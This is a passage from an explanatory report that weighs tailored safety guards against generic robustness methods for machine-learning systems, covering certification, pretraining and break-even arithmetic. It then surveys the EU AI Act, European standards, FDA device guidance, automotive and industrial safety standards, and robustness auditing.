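Most of the comparisons that favoured tailored methods tested hazards that researchers had chosen in advance. Such tests give an advantage to methods built for those hazards, and they exclude the cost of building and maintaining the methods. The case for generic methods depends largely on that cost and on hazards that were not anticipated.

### Failures that nobody listed

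Designers cannot foresee every failure, and they can misjudge the ones they do foresee. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 general vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 image changes. On one of the two test sets, severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which displaces nearby pixels slightly, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity. Ranking these hazards by how bad the images looked would therefore have led an engineer to defend against the wrong ones.

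This argument is weaker against guards that act on outputs. The designers of the water tank's filter, or of a rule that ties a car's speed to how far it can see, have to foresee the harmful result but not its cause. The argument remains strong when a guard relies on a sensor that may be wrong, or when nobody can say which outputs are harmful, as with a cancer classifier, where either answer may be right.

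### Old assumptions and expensive experts

Tailored assumptions become outdated, as when a new pump fills a tank faster than its guard was designed for. Generic methods can become outdated too. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note that proof methods built for one network architecture often need adapting for new kinds of layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it uses only the classifier's predictions. A tank's mass balance also holds whichever network runs the plant, although its measured constants may change.

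Expert knowledge is also costly to encode, and a second plant may need it encoded again. Suppose a guard takes $50,000 of expert work per plant, while a generic method costs $400,000 to develop and $10,000 to install at each plant. The generic method is cheaper for a company with more than ten plants. Its advantage depends on the number of different settings, not the number of devices. A carmaker can spread the cost of one guard over a million identical cars, but water utilities with different tanks and pumps need separate guards.

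### Comparable evidence

Buyers can compare products more easily if the makers use common methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports on a yearly competition among researchers who prove properties of neural networks. The organisers prescribe the computing environment so that a faster machine is not mistaken for a better method.

Small differences between products mean little unless the products are tested under the same rules. *GWMDriveVLA* found that some papers on driving models report the best of several planned paths, chosen using the correct answer, which a car on the road doesn't have. Choosing the best of six paths this way raised scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points out of 100, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier methods.

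However, this is an argument for common tests, which can also be used to evaluate tailored defences. A common test also doesn't guarantee a stable result. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concerns differences between copies of a model trained with different random numbers, so a comparison based on one copy of each model may be partly due to luck.

### The debate over norm-based certification

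The most ambitious generic methods prove that no input change below a set size, measured by an ℓp norm such as L2 or L∞, can alter a model's answer. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend research on these methods in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, but acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear.

Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to tiny changes as a minimal requirement for any model in a security-critical role. Critics had objected that norm limits don't match any real attacker, who may make larger changes but may also lack full control of the input. Mangal and colleagues reply that a proof needs an exact definition of which images count as similar, and nobody has exactly defined "looks the same to a person". If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

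Their other main argument is that a proof ends the cycle of new attacks defeating each defence. Suppose a network is correct and certified on the same 70% of images, and that images of different classes are always at least twice the limit apart. A change within the limit then can't alter the network's answer on those images or their correct class. Accuracy therefore stays at 70% or more under every attack within the limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

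The method they favour relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, L, which limits how far a network's scores can move for a given change in its input. For L2 changes, the certified radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

If a network's top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5 and its Lipschitz constant L is 1, no change to the input smaller than about 0.35 can alter the answer. Checking this takes one run of the network, compared with about 2,000 for randomized smoothing. But developers have to build the network so that L is small and known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, and a change of about 0.07 erased that lead. They also point out that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite L unless developers modify it, so a method that is generic across tasks can still exclude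 a popular kind of network.

The main critics, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), argue in *Position* that a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input, because wrong answers can be certified too. For example, an attacker might change an image by 1.0 and reach a point where the network gives a wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.35, making the certificate valid but useless. Mangal and colleagues' proof does not exclude this case, because it assumes that the attacker stays within the certified limit. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about how useful that assumption is in practice.

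The attacker can also choose a kind of change that the norm measures poorly. These certificates often use an L2 limit of 36/255, which is too small to cover changing every value in a typical ImageNet input by one brightness level and rarely covers a rotation. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which owners trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection can help, but think this misunderstanding is likely.

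Later work has answered some of the practical objections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 defence, scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion weights. On ImageNet, the network classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified for the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared with. This is real progress, but the best undefended models classify about 91% of unaltered images correctly. Losing 34 points of accuracy, as the first version does, for protection against such small changes is a poor trade-off for almost any safety-critical system.

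Mangal and colleagues argue that no such sacrifice is necessary in principle, because if the classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. That may well be true, but as they admit, it doesn't mean training can find that function.

The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs, and presented a replacement that they proved correct. According to Brau and colleagues, one cause of such errors is that a common algorithm approaches L from below, so stopping it early gives too small a value. If the true L is 2 and the program uses 1.6, every certified radius is 25% too large.

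Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for randomized smoothing by replacing most of the repeated runs with a quick check. On ImageNet, this cut the runs per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. The guarantee also became an average one, so an attack may change the answer undetected on up to 5% of inputs. If wheelchair users appeared in 3% of a car's images, the check could miss successful attacks on all of those images and still meet the 5% limit.

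Certification researchers now concede much of the criticism. Brau and colleagues accept the point about wrong answers, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds that certified accuracy generally guarantees nothing about other kinds of change, or about inputs very different from the test data. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) gives a reason to doubt even the minimal-requirement argument for some devices. In a neural interface, which turns signals from the nervous system into commands, a change that is small in norm may still matter to the user. Certification is therefore most useful as one of several component tests, for a system whose attackers can make only small changes.

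### Pretraining on large, varied data

For unintended changes, pretraining is a stronger alternative to tailored methods than certification or adversarial training. It often improves ordinary accuracy too, as CLIP did on tumour patches. Many new driving systems depend on it. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) describes how vision-language-action models replace a set of task-specific components with one pretrained network that produces a path from camera images and an instruction.

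*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi et al., 2025) compared language-based driving models with two that use no language. The language-based models were more robust under most of the sensor corruptions, such as fog and darkness, though still not robust enough. They were also vulnerable to corrupted instructions, including missing words, passengers' conversation and malicious text. The other two models take no text, so they cannot fail in this way. Pretraining had added a new kind of input, and designers would have to foresee how it could fail.

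*GWMDriveVLA* reports that ten released or reproduced versions of earlier language-based models lost an average of 1.1 to 7.2 points out of 100 when their images were blurred or dark. A model with eight billion weights lost 1.89 points less under blur than one with two billion, although their scores on clean images were almost the same. Size seemed to help, but it may not explain the whole difference because the two models also differed in how their training began. A model that calls no vision-language network lost 1.8 points, about as much as many of the language-based ones.

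Training on the expected corruptions was about as effective as using the larger model. Adding blurred and darkened images cut the smaller model's loss under those conditions from 2.20 points to 0.38, without lowering its score on clean images. Among other corruptions, it helped almost only with motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. Combining a large pretrained model with this augmentation worked best. Compared with the best earlier model, it cut the average loss from 1.09 points to about 0.31 under the corruptions used in training, and from 0.89 to about 0.60 under three others. Further training of the large network's vision-language part helped only when the images included the corruptions, so it was still necessary to think about likely hazards, even with pretraining.

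The general models tested by Saxena and colleagues show the same mix of broad strength and sharp weaknesses. On the test set with the upside-down images, 64% to 90% of mild corruptions lowered a model's score by no more than one point, but the worst change lowered each model's score by 26 to 34 points. The largest losses came from resampling or warping the image. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the worst loss was 26.3 points for a model with four billion weights and 29.4 for one with 30 billion.

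Pretraining is also a poor defence against deliberate attacks. Mangal and colleagues argue that adversarial examples lie outside the natural data that larger models learn from, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to remove them. The earlier gesture-recognition tests support this, since a large pretrained transformer became robust to attacks only after adversarial training.

### A break-even calculation

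How much of the risk must designers foresee before a tailored guard is the better choice? Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a guard stops 90% of foreseen failures and no others, while a generic method stops 40% of all failures. If foreseen failures make up a share f of the risk, the guard prevents 0.9f of it and the generic method prevents 0.4. The two are equal when

f = 0.4 / 0.9 = 44%,

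so the guard prevents more once over 44% of the risk is foreseen. If the two methods fail independently, using both prevents 1 − (1 − 0.9f) × (1 − 0.4) of the risk.

| Share of risk foreseen | Guard alone | Generic method alone | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 40% | 56% |
| 44% | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 72% |
| 80% | 72% | 40% | 83% |

Using both methods looks attractive throughout, but they are unlikely to be independent. Generic training helps most with changes that resemble its training data, and developers tend to include the hazards they have thought of. Suppose that 60% of the risk is foreseen, and that the generic method stops 60% of foreseen failures but only 10% of the rest. It still stops 40% overall, but it and the guard together prevent only 62% of the risk, instead of the 72% they would prevent if they were independent, because more of the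 failures it stops are ones the guard would have stopped anyway.

The two methods may also share a component. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems use the same pretrained image encoders, such as CLIP, and that a weakness in an encoder passes to every system built on it. A guard that reads the scene through the same encoder as the driving model may therefore miss the same pedestrian the model misses. In the worst case, where the guard already stops everything the generic method stops, adding the generic method to the 60% example leaves the total at 54%.

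Side effects also move the break-even point. If the generic method reduces clean accuracy and so causes 10 new failures for every 100 original ones, its net benefit falls to 30%, and the guard is better once a third of the risk is foreseen. A guard that causes crashes by braking unnecessarily would raise the break-even point.

Nobody can measure f directly, because unforeseen failures are not on any list. A company could estimate f by checking how many past incidents were on the hazard list written beforehand. The Zoox smoke incident would count as foreseen, so it casts doubt on the assumption that a guard stops 90% of the failures its designers foresee.

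### Conditions that favour each choice

The choice depends mostly on what engineers know about the problem. If they can define the harmful result and measure how close the system is to it, as with a tank's level, a generic method will rarely do better than a guard designed for that system. Nobody can write a formula for a tumour, so a pathology team has to start from a generic pretrained model and then add what the team does know, such as how stains vary. Partial knowledge needs more caution, because crude rules made one of the insulin monitors worse on clean data.

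A company whose cameras, software and cities change every few months may do better with a generic method that it can rerun automatically, provided that it also repeats the tests. Tailoring suits a more stable setting, such as a plant that replaces a pump once in ten years and can recalculate its thresholds each time.

A generic method tends to be the better choice when a system must work in many different settings, especially when each setting has few experts. Different parts of the system can also use different approaches. For example, a company could use one pretrained model everywhere and write a separate guard only for the sites where a failure could kill someone.

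Severe but rare failures can justify a guard that covers little else. Suppose that, of every 100 failures, 99 cause $1,000 of damage each and one causes $1 million. Stopping 40% of the minor failures saves about $40,000, while a guard that stops 90% of the severe ones saves an average of $900,000. The 44% threshold therefore applies to risk weighted by harm, not to a count of failures. If engineers cannot describe the severe failure well enough to build a guard, a generic method may be the only defence available. One that stops 40% of failures would still let most disasters through, so the operator may also have to restrict where the system runs or keep a person in control.

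## What do laws and standards require?

Lawmakers and standards bodies also have to choose between generic and specific approaches. A *horizontal* rule applies to AI systems in every sector, while a *sector* rule applies to one kind of product, such as cars or medical devices. Horizontal rules can cover a new product before anyone has written specific rules for it, but their wording has to fit products as different as a tumour classifier and a water pump. Sector rules can set exact tests, but someone has to write and update them for each kind of product.

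### The robustness duty in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors, and Article 15 is its main provision on robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the article covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act sets no metric or threshold for these requirements. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness they tested.

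Article 15 doesn't require adversarial training or any other particular defence. It comes closest in suggesting optional redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, and a simplex fallback would fit that description. The article also requires measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data "where appropriate". Since these measures may prevent, detect or respond to an attack, a manufacturer could choose adversarial training, an attack detector or better protection of the sensor's signal. According to the non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

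Unlike most of the research literature, the article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem rather than a robustness problem. The European Commission has requested separate standards for the two, so a manufacturer that follows only the robustness standard may have done nothing about attackers.

### Which products, and when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards that manufacturers need were not ready. It also changed how the Act applies to some products.

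| System | How the robustness duty applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale | Directly, unless device law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
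| Vehicle | Through later rules under vehicle-approval law | No single date |

For medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because existing device law covers them. The duties in Article 15 could be among those limited. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk duties. Until standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. For vehicles, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't bind a carmaker directly.

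Under the amended definition, a plant's learned controller counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A controller that only saves energy in a water utility's pumps has no safety function, but it could still qualify if its failure might contaminate the supply.

Systems already on the market are largely exempt. A company that sells the first unit of a diagnostic scanner in July 2028 can keep selling the same model after the August deadline without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the company later redesigned the scanner to make it more robust, all the high-risk duties would apply, which might discourage the improvement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

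### The missing robustness standard

Because Article 15 is so vague, manufacturers need something more definite to follow. The Act provides for *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a product meets a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product complies with the corresponding legal duty unless they can prove otherwise.

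The existing international series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, is too general for this purpose. Tamponi and colleagues describe its three parts as they stood in late 2025:

- Part 1 gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Statistical methods measure a drop in performance on a test set, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement.
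- Part 2 describes formal methods, but Europe had not adopted it.
- Part 3, still in preparation, is to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

The series applies only to neural networks and doesn't distinguish between their uses. It describes ways to test a model but leaves the choice of defence, perturbations and pass mark to the manufacturer.

An early version of *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, described a planned European standard, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft). The standard was to set high-level horizontal requirements for accuracy and robustness and provide a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications.

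It is unclear what the draft standard prEN 18229-2 now covers. DIN lists a 2026 draft (edition dated January 2027) titled "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, a programme that supports European standards experts, also lists prEN 18229-2 as the transparency standard. On 4 August 2026, the committee began separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5).

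Most likely, the committee split the original draft and DIN's title is out of date. If so, a manufacturer that buys the 2026 draft for its robustness requirements will probably get the wrong document. Part 5 may reuse text from the earlier draft, so it could be further along than its start date suggests. The newer abstracts for transparency and accuracy describe documents that are not specific to any sector, and no longer mention a method for adapting them. The method may have been omitted only to shorten the abstracts, but nothing in them indicates that a pathology company or a carmaker will get its own tests.

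The delay affects the whole programme. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, in October 2025 they set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which could skip a final vote if the public consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but by late October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

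### Common standards or sector standards?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that horizontal standards can ever be specific enough for robustness, so they propose three layers. Horizontal standards would set shared principles and terms. Below them, each domain would have its own standard listing relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The third layer would be a repository of good practices, benchmarks and *sandboxes*, which are supervised settings for testing a system before sale. Manufacturers could propose new methods for the repository, so it could change faster than a formal standard.

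For the kidney classifier discussed earlier, the horizontal standard might require its developers to state what must stay stable, under which changes and within what tolerance. A pathology standard would add stains, scanners and differences between laboratories to the list of changes. The repository might recommend testing on slides from at least one hospital left out of training, and could include a better test as soon as someone developed one.

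In a 2024 report that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for a small number of common, or horizontal, requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. A few common standards are easier to write and maintain, give buyers and regulators a shared vocabulary, and cover products that belong to no established sector. But the Centre also wanted these requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request is more flexible, since it allows for domain-specific requirements where relevant and calls for at least a range of technical options.

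The missed deadlines strengthen the practical case for common standards. The committee has struggled to finish about ten, so a full set for every domain could take many more years. Tamponi and colleagues' repository would avoid some of this delay, but manufacturers that followed its advice would not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives. Manufacturers might also propose tests that their own products pass. The best compromise may be to start with domains whose hazards are well documented, such as pathology, and use the common standard everywhere else.

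### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices already have layers of this kind. The most general one for AI is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the agency issued as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized. FDA gave it second priority in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027.

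The draft recommends that a manufacturer's application to sell a device include a risk assessment, a description of the data and the model, validation results, cybersecurity information, and plans for monitoring performance after sale. It also suggests collecting evidence on whether the device benefits patients of different races, sexes and ages similarly. The draft distinguishes the model from the whole device, so a manufacturer cannot treat a good test score for the model as evidence about the rest of the device. Even the final version will not be binding, so it could not make adversarial training compulsory. Manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

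FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, such as retraining a classifier on slides from new scanners, so that the agency can review the plan once instead of reviewing every update.

The 2025 draft refers makers of automated insulin systems and similar devices to more specific guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control*. For many moderate-risk devices, the agency also sets *special controls*, which are binding requirements for a single type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two new examples. One covers software that analyses images from a camera the patient swallows, and addresses algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility. The agency first applied these controls in December 2023, almost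 three years before publishing them as a general rule.

Special controls can be very precise. Those that the FDA set in 2018 for glucose sensors that work with insulin pumps include separate accuracy limits for low, normal and high readings. When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings are within 15 mg/dL of the true level. The rule also forbids certain dangerous errors in the manufacturer's study, such as a reading below 70 when the true level is above 180. Forecasting errors call for tailored requirements like these, which manufacturers can meet in any way they choose. But the requirements apply to a study before sale, which cannot reveal a later manufacturing fault like the one in Abbott's sensors.

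### Automated driving

International car standards divide hazards by their cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in fog. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and to search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components and requires an argument, supported by evidence, that a component meets its safety requirements.

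Some UN rules set outcomes that a test track can check. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, specifies when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. In the original version, the car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where Δv is the difference in speed and the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula amounts to a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s².

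This is a system-level, closed-loop requirement. The car must stop in time, whether it uses an adversarially trained detector or an ordinary one with a good radar. Because a few track tests cover only a small part of what a car will meet, assessors also audit the manufacturer's safety analysis. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which countries aimed to adopt in 2026, puts more weight on such audits and on monitoring cars in use. To address attacks, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, but it does not prescribe adversarial training.

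### Industrial control

Industrial functional-safety standards are more specific about techniques. IEC 61508, the main one, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure. Engineers therefore also have to show that they developed the system suitably, and the standard lists recommended techniques for each level.

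These lists favour tailored guards over learned components. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three highest levels, but recommends a monitor on a separate computer as one of its techniques. A plant owner can most easily satisfy the standard by leaving the learned controller out of the safety function and letting a conventional system shut the plant down, which is close to the simplex architecture.

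A separate series of standards, IEC 62443, covers security and defines four levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. In effect, the plant owner chooses a threat model and then applies the matching requirements. For example, a controller must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. For the water tank, that state could be a closed inlet valve.

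The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2013 system requirements of IEC 62443 don't include a test for a learned detector whose training data contain an unnoticed attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers that threat. Common rules can therefore fill gaps in sector rules written before machine learning became widespread, even though the sector rules cover safe plant shutdown in much more detail.

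### What an audit should cover

Where the rules set only an outcome, someone has to judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough. A provider that breaches the AI Act's robustness duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out to list what any framework for auditing AI robustness should cover.

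The researchers kept 74 of the 2,890 records from their literature search and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which was not rated in the survey.

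The extra requirement matters for systems built on shared pretrained models. A hospital's classifier may depend on another company's foundation model, and an update to that model could change the classifier's behaviour even if the classifier's developer changed nothing. An auditor who examined only the developer's code and test results could miss this.

The requirements do not specify which test to use, because the right test depends on the system and on what the auditor can access. For example, an auditor without access to development records cannot check whether test images also appeared in the training data.

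The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Practitioners can easily agree that each of 43 sensible items is relevant, but an auditor with limited time needs to know which ones to check first. Owotogbe and colleagues also have not yet tested the list in real audits, so nobody knows whether it helps auditors find more unsafe systems.
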